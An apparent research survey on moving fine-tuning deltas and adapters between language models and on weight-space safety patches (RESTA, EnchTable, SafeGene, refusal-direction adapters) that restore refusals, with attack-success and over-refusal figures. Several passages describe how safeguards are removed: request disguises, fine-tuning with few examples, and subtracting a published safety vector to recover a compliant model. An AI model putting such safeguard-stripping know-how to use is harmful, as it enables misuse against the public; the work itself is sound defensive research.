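General instruction-following seems to transfer better than maths. Lin and colleagues also added the complete instruct delta of the finished OLMo 2 7B to checkpoint 3. IFEval rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, close to the official instruct model's 75.6%, but GSM8K rose only from 24.4% to 40.2%, less than half of the official 85.3%. Refusal differs from general instruction-following, but it is also a habit of responding in a certain way, which probably needs less from the base model than arithmetic does. When the same delta was added to a very weak checkpoint, IFEval barely changed and MMLU fell from chance level (25.0%) to 1.4%.

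More training can repair a failed port. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged combination of checkpoint 5 and the delta from checkpoint 1, its GSM8K score rose from 19.6% to 78.6%. This was higher than the 75.5% from fine-tuning checkpoint 5 directly, although the combination had in effect received two rounds of training. Porting first and training afterwards also reached good scores in fewer steps, so a delta that fails by itself can still give a head start to anyone with data and computing power.

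### Linear connectivity

Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by linear connectivity. Two checkpoints are linearly connected if mixing their weights in any proportion gives a model that works about as well as they do. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in one checkpoint and 0.60 in the other, it is 0.55 in an even mixture. Lin and colleagues infer this property from which deltas worked on which checkpoints and do not report testing the mixtures.

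A very small network shows how two good models can fail this test. It has two internal units, each of which multiplies the input by one weight and then another, and the network adds the results.

- In network A, the first unit has weights 3 and 3, and the second has 1 and 1. An input of 1 gives 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10.
- Network B has the same units in the opposite order. An input of 1 gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10.
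- An even mixture has the weight 2 everywhere, and gives 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8.

A and B always behave identically, but the mixture does not behave like either of them.

The same mismatch makes porting fine-tuning from A to B fail. Suppose fine-tuning changes the second weight of A's first unit from 3 to 4, which raises A's output from 10 to 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13. The delta is +1 at that position, but in B the weak unit is there, so adding the delta gives only 1 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 11. Moving the +1 to B's second unit gives the intended result, 1 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 13.

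Real models have thousands of units in each layer, and nothing makes two separate pretraining runs put them in the same order, so identical matrix shapes are not enough for a useful merge. Reordering is unlikely to be the problem for the OLMo 2 checkpoints, which come from a single run; more training had changed what their units do.

### Re-basin: putting the units in the same order

Re-basin means reordering one model's units to match another's before combining them. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. This is difficult because attention heads are groups of units that work together, and the method must not mix units from different heads. It first pairs the heads of the two models, using a comparison that doesn't depend on the order of their units. It then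 matches the units within each pair, reorders the remaining layers, and applies the same reordering to the delta.

The method needs both base checkpoints, but no data and no training, and one matching serves every delta made on the same base. (A publisher can also rearrange units deliberately so that merging fails.)

Rinaldi and colleagues tested it on two versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. The versions had different pretraining datasets. The table shows how adding a delta to the new version changed its accuracy.

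| Task | New version alone | Plain addition | After re-basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.02 | −7.62 | +4.95 |
| Textures | 47.50 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Traffic signs | 43.42 | −5.39 | +1.10 |
| House numbers | 45.97 | −22.00 | +3.64 |

Re-basin turned losses into small gains. The fine-tune that supplied the house-number delta scored above 95%, while the new version reached 49.6% with that delta. Re-basin did well at limiting damage to other abilities. Plain addition of the delta also lowered the score on an unrelated image test by 16.45 points, and re-basin reduced that loss to 0.48. When ten labelled images per class were used to set the delta's strength in each layer, the gain on house numbers rose to 10.52 points, so a little data helped more than the reordering alone.

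Later methods use a small amount of data from the start. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, compute a few gradients on the new model, which indicate how each weight should change to improve at the task, and filter the old delta by the gradients' signs. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, transfer deltas between models whose layers differ in width by matching a delta's effect on the models' internal signals. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) uses a small set of examples to align both these signals and the gradients. It describes a significant gap between earlier porting methods and direct fine-tuning.

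### LoRA-X and ProLoRA for image models

Adapters raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, designed an adapter for image generators that is easier to port. Any weight matrix W can be split into a ranked list of directions, each with a strength, by a standard calculation called singular value decomposition:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U and V are the directions, and Σ holds their strengths. An ordinary LoRA adapter can change W in any direction. A LoRA-X adapter changes only the strengths of the 320 strongest directions, so it can strengthen or weaken what the base model already does but cannot add new directions. To transfer the adapter to a new model, Farhadzadeh and colleagues project the change onto that model's directions, using only layers where the two models' directions are similar.

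Porting needs only the two base checkpoints, but the method works on adapters trained in this form, not on the ordinary adapters already in circulation.

One test used projection to move an adapter for a visual style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a smaller model derived from it. On a score for image quality and match to the prompt, the ported adapter got 0.307, and an adapter trained directly on the smaller model got 0.296. An ordinary LoRA adapter fell from 0.315 to 0.247 under the same projection. Copying the strength changes without projecting them gave a score of 0.124. The paper's measure of how hard an adapter is to port was low within each of two families of image models and higher between them. The paper leaves porting across families as an open problem.

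*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to ordinary adapters with a method called ProLoRA. The method splits an adapter into a part that lies along the base model's own directions and a part that lies outside them, then moves each part to its counterpart in the new model. It again requires both models' weights but no training data.

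One test of ProLoRA used adapters that teach an image generator to draw one particular object, and ported them from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. On a measure of resemblance to the real object, SSD-1B scored 0.352 with no adapter, 0.475 with a plain copy, 0.501 with ProLoRA and 0.539 with an adapter trained on it directly. ProLoRA kept about 80% of the gain from direct training, and the plain copy about 66%. Between models this closely related, porting works even with a plain copy, and careful alignment improves the result.

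### Cross-LoRA between language models

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, tried to move adapters between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. This is harder because the models were pretrained separately and their matrices differ in size. Cross-LoRA finds the strongest directions in corresponding matrices of the two models, calculates the transformation that best fits one set of directions to the other, and uses it to project the adapter into the new model. It needs no data and took about six minutes on a data-centre graphics card. However, the projection formula in the paper multiplies out only if both matrices have the same size, which is puzzling because the method is meant to handle matrices of different sizes.

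Xia and colleagues report that ported adapters improved accuracy by 0.848% on average relative to the base model, and directly trained adapters by 0.976%. However, the sixteen comparisons in their results table average about 0.67% and 1.32%, so porting brought roughly half the benefit of direct training. By either set of figures, there was very little benefit to transfer. The models had already been instruction-trained and did well on the four question-answering tests. On tests of this kind, a 0.67% improvement is about five more correct answers per thousand questions. Four of the sixteen ported results equal the base model's score.

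The best result was a 5.26% improvement for Gemma on hard school science questions. Adapters transferred better between models with similar internal designs, such as Llama and Qwen. These results are weak evidence that adapters can work across unrelated language models, and they do not show that every behaviour can be transferred.

### Ordinary updates and new generations

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to adapters on a phone when its manufacturer updates the base model. Each adapter had learned how one person tags films, choosing from 15 tags. The researchers first copied adapters from Qwen3-4B to a refreshed version with the same architecture, and average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%. A generic adapter made for the refreshed model scored 44.5%, so the copied adapters had lost about half of the accuracy gained from personalization.

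Average accuracy understates the change, because two models can have nearly the same score and succeed on noticeably different questions. Of the questions the old model answered correctly, the copied adapter got 23% wrong. Retraining on the user's own labelled history left average accuracy almost unchanged, but the retrained model still got 17% of those questions wrong.

Copying works even less well across generations. Qwen3.5 has fewer layers than Qwen3, replaces three quarters of its attention layers with another type, and divides text into different units, so the old adapter cannot be loaded. Chen and colleagues used their own implementation of a published method to map an adapter from one version of Microsoft's Phi to a newer one. The newer model scored 8.9% with the mapped adapter and 26.3% without an adapter.

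The paper's own solution transfers behaviour instead of weights. The old model with its adapter labels a set of film descriptions, and a new adapter is trained on those labels. When the descriptions came from the user's stored history, accuracy stayed at its earlier level across three changes of model generation and came within 1.7 points of full retraining. One such migration took 38 minutes on a phone. The method needs the old model, suitable prompts and some training, but the two models' weights don't have to be aligned.

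### What this means for refusals

None of these porting experiments reports a refusal rate or an attack success rate. Lin and colleagues measured performance in maths, science, knowledge and instruction-following. Cao and colleagues added tool use and medicine. The adapter studies used tasks involving images, multiple-choice questions, film tags, product ratings and headlines. IFEval, which tests instruction-following, can't substitute for either rate because a model that obeyed every harmful request could still get full marks on it.

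Refusals probably transfer between close versions. Meta's instruct delta contains everything that changed in post-training, including whatever the model learned about harmful requests, and porting adds all of it. If refusals transfer as MATH scores did, Llama 3.1 with the old delta would refuse much as Llama 3.0 Instruct does, and would lack any safety improvements Meta made in between. The 14-point miss on IFEval makes this prediction less certain.

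Other research suggests that refusals can move with weights, though it has not tested transfer to new model versions. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplants selected weights between a base model and its safety-trained counterpart to find which ones carry refusals. The results point to the MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately, and to blocks in the middle of the network. LoRA-X attaches only to attention layers, so a safety patch in that form might transfer successfully but leave out much of what produces refusals. This would be easy to check, but nobody seems to have done so.

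These results also apply to deltas that remove safeguards, so a minor update to a base model probably does not disable those already in circulation. A new generation with a different architecture prevents direct copying of a delta, but someone can still train the new model to remove its safeguards, and fewer than 100 examples have been enough to do this in the past.

When a ported update keeps only part of its effect, the defender is hurt more than the attacker. A clinic needs its ported patch to work on nearly every harmful request and to leave harmless ones alone, so keeping 80% of the effect may not be enough. An attacker needs only one version that complies with harmful requests often enough, and can discard the rest. Porting methods that look mediocre by these papers' standards could therefore still help an attacker.

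Like the specialist adapters that Arazzi and colleagues tested, a ported language or medical delta could also leave a model answering harmful requests. An operator who had tested only the original fine-tune would not know. Lin and colleagues added their Turkish delta to a model that already had safety training, but measured only whether its answers in Turkish improved.

Chen and colleagues' count of lost answers would be a good basis for the missing test. An operator could count the harmful requests that the old patched model refused but the ported version answers. To catch over-refusal, the operator could also count the harmless requests that the old model answered but the ported version refuses. Average scores would not reveal either change. Some researchers have since ported safety updates on purpose and measured attack success rates directly.

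## Safety updates taken from one model and added to others

The simplest way to make a safety patch is to subtract an unsafe model's weights from a safe model's. The difference should contain whatever makes the safe model refuse harmful requests, and an operator can add it to a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses them. Researchers have built several patches on this idea and measured attack success rates, unlike the people who moved fine-tuning between Llama versions.

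### RESTA and the damaged copy

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria, 2024) introduced RESTA ("restoring safety through task arithmetic"), a method meant to repair a fine-tuned model's refusals without further training.

The base model looks like the obvious choice for the unsafe model. However, the difference between an instruct model and its base also contains what the model learned about following instructions, and adding all of that to a fine-tune would change much more than its refusals. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead copied the instruct model and deliberately damaged the copy's safety while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. They call the difference between the two a safety vector:

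safety vector = safe model − damaged copy

patched fine-tune = fine-tune + γ × safety vector

γ sets the strength of the patch and was 0.5 in the main experiments. Suppose one weight is 0.62 in the safe model and 0.58 in the damaged copy, so the vector is +0.04 at that position. If a medical fine-tune has moved the weight to 0.59, the patch raises it to 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.61.

The justification is a simple picture of what fine-tuning does. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat it as a useful change that teaches the task plus an unwanted step of length λ against the safety vector:

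fine-tune = safe model + task change − λ × safety vector

Adding γ times the vector leaves an unwanted step of λ − γ. If γ equals λ, the damage cancels exactly. If γ is too small, some damage remains, and if it is too large, the model becomes more cautious than it originally was. Nobody knows λ in advance, and real fine-tuning may not undo safety in the same direction as deliberate damage does, so this account needs to be tested.

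The researchers tested RESTA on five fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B Chat: three for instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, one for writing code and one for maths. They made each one twice, once as a LoRA adapter and once by full fine-tuning. On three existing sets of harmful requests, RESTA cut the average attack success rate from 18.6% to 5.1% for the LoRA fine-tunes, and from 9.2% to about 1.5% for the full ones, which is about the same as the original Llama 2 model. The LoRA result includes an extra step that drops a random 30% of the fine-tune's own changes and enlarges the rest. Without that step, the rate was 6.2%.

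A fourth set of requests was harder, but it is a weaker test because it overlaps with material used to make the vector. On this set, the patch cut the rate for the LoRA fine-tunes from 33.6% to 12.2%, still well above the original model's 2.2%. With the requests translated into Vietnamese, the patch cut the rate from 53.6% to 27.4%.

The patch lowered scores on the tasks each fine-tune was trained for by about 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. The tests included no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so over-refusal could have risen undetected. Bhardwaj and colleagues used only one model and left transfer to other models for later work.

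### When plain addition does harm

RESTA was less dependable on newer models. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models to sort news articles by topic. On Qwen2.5 7B, RESTA restored most refusals without lowering accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 69%, and the model still refused only 51% of the harmful requests in one of three test sets.

They blame parts of the safety vector that are unrelated to safety. Their variant, LSSF, assumes that refusals depend on a few directions in each weight matrix. It identifies these directions from the safe model's internal activity on harmful requests and adds only the part of the safety vector that lies along them. With LSSF, the Llama news classifier kept 85% accuracy and refused nearly every harmful request in all three sets.

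Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, found a worse failure, in which applying RESTA to a public medical fine-tune of Llama 3 8B raised its attack success rate from 8.3% to 23.3%. A clinic that installed this patch without testing it would have nearly tripled its model's attack success rate.

EnchTable changes both halves of RESTA. It gets its vector by comparing a surrogate, a safety-trained model with the same architecture as the fine-tune, with a damaged copy. A mathematical constraint keeps the damaged copy's behaviour changing in proportion to its weights, which should give a vector with fewer unrelated changes. The same vector is then added to many fine-tunes, whether they were made from the instruct model or directly from the base model, so it sometimes has to work on a model that never had the official safety training.

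The second half of the method adjusts the vector to each fine-tune in two steps. EnchTable first sets the overall strength by comparing sizes:

strength = β × (size of the fine-tune's delta ÷ size of the safety vector)

With the default β of 0.1, the patch is a tenth as large as the change that taught the model its speciality. EnchTable then calculates an interference score s for each layer and multiplies the layer's patch by e^(−s). The score is high when the main directions of the safety vector overlap with those of the fine-tune's delta. A layer with no overlap gets the full patch, one with a score of 1 gets 37% of it, and one with a score of 2 gets 14%. This requires the weights of the fine-tune and of its starting model, but none of the fine-tune's training data.

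The table shows results, in percent, for three public fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B. The EnchTable columns are for a version that patches only MLP layers in the middle of the network, where the transplant experiments mentioned earlier also located refusals.

| Fine-tune | Attack success, unpatched | With RESTA | With EnchTable | Task score, unpatched | With RESTA | With EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
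| Code | 80.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
| Maths | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 59.6 |
| Medicine | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 73.8 |

All three patched models did slightly better than Meta's official Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 3.0% on the same harmful requests. Only the code model's performance dropped noticeably, by about three points. EnchTable took 395 seconds, compared with about five hours for conventional preference training that worked less well.

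The results on other architectures are more mixed. On a Qwen2.5 coding model, EnchTable lowered the attack success rate from 32.4% to 5.4%, and RESTA lowered it to 5.6%. On a Mistral fine-tune, RESTA had no effect, while EnchTable lowered the rate from 64.8% to 15.0%, a large improvement, though the model was still not safe. EnchTable also raised both models' coding scores by a few points. The attack success rate on a reasoning model fine-tuned for Japanese fell from 62.8% to 12.0%.

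EnchTable's results depend heavily on the surrogate model. When Wu and colleagues used the base model as the surrogate, the code model's attack success rate was 72.7%, compared with 2.9% when they used the instruct model. This makes sense, since a vector can only carry refusals that the surrogate has. They present the scaling as a way to limit interference, but it also seems to enlarge the vector. When they added the vector without scaling, the code model's task scores stayed exactly the same and its attack success rate remained about 80%, apparently because the raw vector was too small to have any effect.

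Adding more of the patch does not always help either. The code model's attack success rate fell as β rose to about 0.12, then went up again. It was below the official model's rate only when β was between about 0.10 and 0.14. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy worried about the resources this kind of tuning takes, and asked for more tasks and more recent models. All the models had 7 or 8 billion weights.

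The measured rates of unsafe replies are also somewhat doubtful. Three rival methods damaged the Qwen coding model so badly that it scored zero on code and answered an ordinary question with repeated symbols, yet the automatic judge rated between 55% and 76% of the damaged models' replies as unsafe. Nonsense doesn't help anyone do harm, so some of the rates in such comparisons probably reflect the judge's mistakes. The very low rates after patching are easier to trust because the patched models still did their tasks well.

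Wu and colleagues also tried ten ways of disguising harmful requests. Slang, misspellings and role play rarely worked on the patched models. Misrepresentation, where the user lies about the purpose of a request, still succeeded between 25% and 45% of the time on the code and maths models, compared with about 60% on the official instruct model.

### SafeGene

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) start from the same pair of models, a safe one and a damaged copy. They attach a LoRA adapter to the damaged copy instead of subtracting the models, and train the adapter until the combination answers harmful requests the way the safe model does. They also train on ordinary requests to preserve usefulness.

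Next they compare how strongly each layer responds to harmful and to harmless requests, and keep the adapter only in layers that respond more to the harmful ones. On Qwen2.5 7B, keeping it in 70% of the layers worked best. They reuse the resulting file, unchanged, on every fine-tune of the same model. For each fine-tune, they use a few safety examples to adjust only one number per layer, which sets the adapter's strength there.

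SafeGene was tested on five models, each fine-tuned separately for four tasks: sorting news, judging the tone of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the four tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with SafeGene |
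|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7 | 42.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 | 51.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.6 | 41.9 | 32.6 |
| GLM-4 9B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 |

Overall, the rate fell from 39.9% to 28.4%. SafeGene undid most or all of the damage from fine-tuning, but only the smaller Qwen2.5 model and GLM-4 ended up with rates much below those they had before fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B improved the least, by 4.4 points.

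These rates are much higher than EnchTable's, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in measurement. Wu and colleagues reported a rate of 3.0% for the official Llama 3 8B Instruct, while the SafeGene experiments, which used other requests and another judge, found 36.7% for Llama 3 8B before any fine-tuning. In the SafeGene experiments, a second judge also rated replies from the Qwen2.5 7B fine-tunes. It counted 80 successful attacks in 2,400 replies without the patch (3.3%) and 11 with it (0.5%). Both judges' ratings show that SafeGene helps, but the first judge's rates, 42.9% without the patch and 32.5% with it, were more than ten times as high.

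Average task accuracy was 90.06% before the patch and 90.12% after it. The average rose only because GLM-4's accuracy at sorting news jumped by almost six points, for no obvious reason. Across the other 19 fine-tunes, accuracy fell by an average of only about a quarter of a point. But all four tasks have short answers from a fixed list, so they would reveal little of any damage to a model's writing or reasoning. The paper does not report over-refusal and advises anyone who deploys the patch to check for it.

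The most useful finding for sharing patches is that SafeGene's fixed file works nearly as well without the per-model adjustment. On one set of harmful requests, where a lower score is safer, the Qwen2.5 7B fine-tunes had an average score of 49.6% without SafeGene, 36.0% with the fixed file alone and 34.6% with the adjustment. An operator with no safety examples of their own would therefore lose only about 1.4 percentage points of the improvement.

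### Models of different sizes

RESTA, EnchTable, LSSF and SafeGene all need matrices of matching shapes, so a patch for an 8B model can't be used on a 3B one. Two other methods avoid this requirement by working with a model's internal signals, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads a prompt.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, look for a single direction in these signals that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then make a small permanent change to the weights that shifts the signals further in that direction. The change is a rank-one matrix, the product of two lists of numbers, and they call the method rank-one safety injection. Only the direction has to come from the donor model, because the other list comes from the recipient's own weights. Researchers can therefore use one model's direction in another if the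 two models' signals have the same length, even if the models have different numbers of layers or weights.

Qwen2.5 14B and 32B meet this condition. On a hard set of disguised harmful requests, the 14B model's attack success rate was 81.2% unpatched, 43.9% with its own direction and 34.5% with the 32B model's. The 32B model's rate fell from 83.3% to 72.6% with its own direction and to 76.9% with the 14B model's. Scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by about two points at most. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have a clearer representation of safety.

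This result is surprising because, as the example of the two small networks showed, the same position can serve different functions in separately trained models. There is therefore no general reason to expect one model's direction to mean anything in another. Qwen's developers may have trained the two sizes in ways that make their directions correspond. A fairly crude push may also be enough to make these models more cautious. A comparison with a random direction would have helped to rule this out, but the paper does not report one for the exchange. The result covers only one pair of models from one developer, so it is too early to say that safety directions transfer well between sizes.

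The method also does little to repair a model whose safeguards have already been weakened. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless material lowered its refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%, and applying the injection afterwards raised it only to 85.5%. Applying the injection before the same fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6%. If this holds for other models, developers can do more good by strengthening a model before release than by publishing a patch for its fine-tuned versions.

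*Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) leaves the recipient's weights unchanged. The method runs the donor and recipient on the same ordinary prompts, records the signals in corresponding layers, and calculates a translation between them. When the recipient is in use, the method translates the recipient's signals into the donor's form, computes what the donor's adapter would have changed, and translates that change back. The adapter still operates on the kind of signal it was trained for, and the two models can differ in width and depth.

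In their safety experiment, they trained an adapter on Llama 3.2 3B to refuse harmful requests wrapped in elaborate fictional scenarios, then transferred it to Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model's attack success rate fell from 36.85% to 20.40%. An adapter trained directly on the larger model finished at 28.55%, but it had reached 21.05% partway through training, so the transferred adapter's advantage is partly due to when the direct training stopped. In the other direction, an adapter from the 8B model lowered the 3B model's rate from 31.3% to 16.4%, while direct training lowered it to 12.2%.

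Command-V is one of the few methods here with a direct measurement of over-refusal. On 221 harmless requests that resemble attacks, the 8B model refused 1.4% at first, 2.3% with its own adapter and 4.5% with the transferred one. The 3B model refused 3.2% at first, 8.6% with its own adapter and 14.5% with the transferred one. The transferred adapter appeared nearly as effective as direct training when tested on harmful requests, but it made the models refuse more harmless ones. If the same is true of SafeGene or EnchTable, their published results would not show it.

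The paper also reports that transfer between models can weaken refusals as well as strengthen them.

### What a published patch gives away

A patch made by subtraction has an awkward property:

1. The patch is the safe model minus the damaged copy.
2. The safe model is already public, or nobody outside the company could have fine-tuned it.
3. The safe model minus the patch is therefore the damaged copy, exact apart from rounding.

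In the example above, 0.62 − 0.04 = 0.58. Someone who publishes such a patch beside the safe model in effect also publishes a model that complies with harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe the safety vector as the delta of an unsafe fine-tune with its sign reversed. The damaged copy is also likely to be capable, because it was made this way to remove safety and keep everything else.

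RESTA and EnchTable work because a single vector suits many fine-tuned models. The same vector with its sign reversed may also work on many models, rather than only undoing the patch in one. Ilharco and colleagues' experiment with toxic text showed that reversing a delta can reverse its effect, but it does not settle how well this works for refusals. The main experiments on these safety patches tested only adding them, so the risk has to be judged from how each patch is built.

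Rescaling the vector hides very little. If a publisher multiplies the whole vector by some number, its direction stays the same and only its strength is uncertain. EnchTable scales each layer separately, which also preserves the direction within each layer. It calculates this scaling separately for each fine-tune, so a publisher who wants strangers to use the method has to give them the original vector anyway.

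Subtracting an LSSF patch from the safe model would not exactly recreate the damaged copy, because LSSF prunes part of the difference between the two. This gives limited protection, though, because LSSF prunes the part that harms general ability and keeps the part that matters for refusals. A patch that isolates safety better might also remove it with less damage to general ability when someone reverses it.

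The argument is weakest for distilled patches such as SafeGene. The adapter makes the damaged copy behave like the safe model without giving it the same weights, and there are many ways to do that. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs their product. The safe model has weights 2 and 4, so it outputs 8, while the damaged copy has weights 1 and 4, so it outputs 4. A distilled patch might add 4 to the copy's second weight, making its output 1 × 8 = 8. Subtracting that patch from the safe model gives weights 2 and 0 and an output of 0, which match neither the damaged copy's weights nor its output. Reversing a SafeGene adapter might still reduce refusals, or it might just produce a worse model. Somebody should test this, because if distilled patches are harder to reverse, that is a good reason to prefer them to patches made by plain subtraction, even where they work slightly less well.

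Rank-one injection involves no damaged copy of the model that could be disclosed. The direction it uses can still be misused, since Abu Shairah and colleagues developed the method by inverting earlier work on weakening refusals.

For popular models, a safety patch probably gives a hostile user little they don't already have. Reversing safety training takes few resources, and models without safeguards are easy to find. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested their injection on four public models whose makers had trained them not to refuse, and restored a good part of the missing refusals. Someone who can download such a model doesn't need to reconstruct one from a safety patch.

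The disclosure matters more for very large models, and when no damaged version is in circulation yet, as in the first days after a release. Wu and colleagues stopped at 8 billion weights because they lacked the computing power for more, and most people who would misuse a model have less of it than a research laboratory does. Subtraction takes far less hardware than training, so a published vector could let them produce a damaged version of a very large model that they could not have trained themselves. As a precaution, Bhardwaj and colleagues withheld the name of an unsafe model that had helped them write test questions, and publishing a safety vector for a new frontier-sized model would disclose considerably more than that.

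A developer can avoid the problem by patching a fine-tune before releasing it, and publishing neither the vector nor the unpatched version. Outsiders then see only the sum of the task change and the patch, and have no simple way to separate them. But this protects only the developer's own fine-tunes, so a clinic that has trained its own medical adapter can't use the patch.

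## The Safety Direction Adapter, one patch for a whole model family

A clinic that has trained its own medical adapter needs a safety patch that works on its fine-tune without further training. Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, aim to provide one in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They calculate a small adapter once from a model family's official instruct model, and an operator can load the same file on any fine-tune of that model.

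### How the adapter works

The idea is close to Abu Shairah and colleagues' rank-one safety injection, which also relies on one direction in a model's internal signals. Han and Takahashi find the direction without training. They run the instruct model on harmful and harmless requests, average the signals for each kind, and subtract one average from the other.

For each matrix it changes, the adapter takes the part of the matrix's output that lies along the direction and adds a scaled copy of that part back to the output. Suppose the output has only two numbers, and the direction lies along the first. A harmful request produces (3, 5) and a harmless one produces (0.6, 5). If the adapter adds a third of the first number, the outputs become (4, 5) and (0.8, 5). The first number rises by 1 for the harmful request and by only 0.2 for the harmless one, so the extra caution should fall mainly on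 harmful requests.

The change is a rank-one matrix, the smallest kind of LoRA adapter, so standard software can load and unload it. Both vectors that form the matrix come from the instruct model, whereas Abu Shairah and colleagues take one of them from the recipient. This should help with a badly damaged fine-tune, because the adapter adds what the instruct model's matrix would have contributed along the direction, even if the fine-tune's own matrix now contributes very little.

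A single refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ. Refusals on safety grounds resemble each other more than they resemble refusals of a vague request or a task the model cannot do. But pushing a model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. One direction may therefore be enough to make a model more cautious, though the model would probably also refuse some harmless requests.

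The direction is also specific to a model family. Han and Takahashi compared the directions of a Llama model and a Qwen model and found them unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about −0.05. They therefore propose a library with one adapter per family. An operator would identify a checkpoint's family, load the matching adapter, and then decide whether the patched model is fit to release.

### Tests on 20 public models

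Han and Takahashi wanted to test models that other people had published, so they searched Hugging Face and found 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small models. They kept 1,298 whose documentation contained certain keywords about training and safety. A language model classified only 147 of those as documenting any safety-related purpose or precaution.

From the better-documented models, they chose seven fine-tunes of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B. They also counted the Llama base model as an eighth fine-tune, since it lacks instruct training. They later added four fine-tunes each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 27B. The selection is not a random sample of the hub, but it covers coding, function calling, content moderation and cybersecurity, and includes models whose makers had deliberately weakened refusals.

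Fifteen benchmarks, with 12,538 prompts in total, give four scores from 0 to 100. Higher is better on all of them:

- **Safety** is the share of harmful requests with which the model does not comply.
- **Cyber** is the same for requests that could help with cyberattacks.
- **Harmless accepted** is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, including many that sound dangerous.
- **General** is the share of correct answers on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

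After fine-tuning, the Llama 3.2 1B group scored 4.9 points below the official instruct model on safety but accepted slightly more harmless requests. The Qwen3 1.7B fine-tunes had lost no safety on average. Their main problem was over-refusal. Their acceptance rate for harmless requests was 20.1 points lower than the official model's, and a patch that strengthens refusals is the wrong fix for that.

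The table shows the average change after loading the adapter, in points.

| Family | Models | Safety | Cyber | Harmless accepted | General | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

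On Llama 3.2 1B, the adapter raised safety more than fine-tuning had lowered it, so the patched models scored higher than the official instruct model. The adapter also raised the safety scores of the small instruct models themselves, and fine-tuning had mostly changed the weights in ways unrelated to the safety direction. These results suggest that the adapter adds caution in general rather than reversing what fine-tuning did.

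The drawbacks were greater in the larger models. At 27B, the share of harmless requests accepted fell from 41.1% to 33.5%, which outweighed the gains in safety. The mean gives all four scores equal weight, but a clinic probably receives far more harmless questions about drugs and poisons than harmful ones, so the patch might be worse for a clinic than the mean suggests.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Loading the adapter lowered the mean of the four scores for seven of the 20 models. Three of the seven were in the Llama 3.2 1B group, where one coding model lost 2.0 points and the most improved model gained 6.5. Another was a pruned and retrained 27B coding model. Some of its matrices no longer had the right shape, so the adapter attached only partly, and the model lost 2.8 points.

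Neither a fine-tune's refusal direction nor the documentation reliably predicted which models would benefit from the adapter. Han and Takahashi measured how closely each fine-tune's refusal direction matched that of its instruct model. The model with the 6.5-point gain had a similarity of only 0.18, and some models with a similarity near 1 gained nothing or got worse. Han and Takahashi advise operators with high safety requirements to test each model with and without the adapter, and treat loading it untested as a stopgap.

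The results also depend on how the direction is calculated. Han and Takahashi tried six methods and present two as their main results, one of which is in the table. On Qwen3 1.7B, another method raised the cyber score by 26.8 points, but the models then accepted only 4.6% of harmless requests. They also recalculated the direction with more ordinary harmless requests for two models on which the adapter had done poorly. Both models then accepted more harmless requests than they did unpatched, though one lost part of its safety gain. Some of the over-refusal may therefore be an avoidable fault of the version in the table.

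### RESTA, SafetyLock and TRACE

Han and Takahashi also tested two earlier patches, RESTA and SafetyLock, on the Llama 3.2 1B group. RESTA adds the difference between a safe model and a damaged copy. Zhu, Yang and colleagues introduced SafetyLock in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024).

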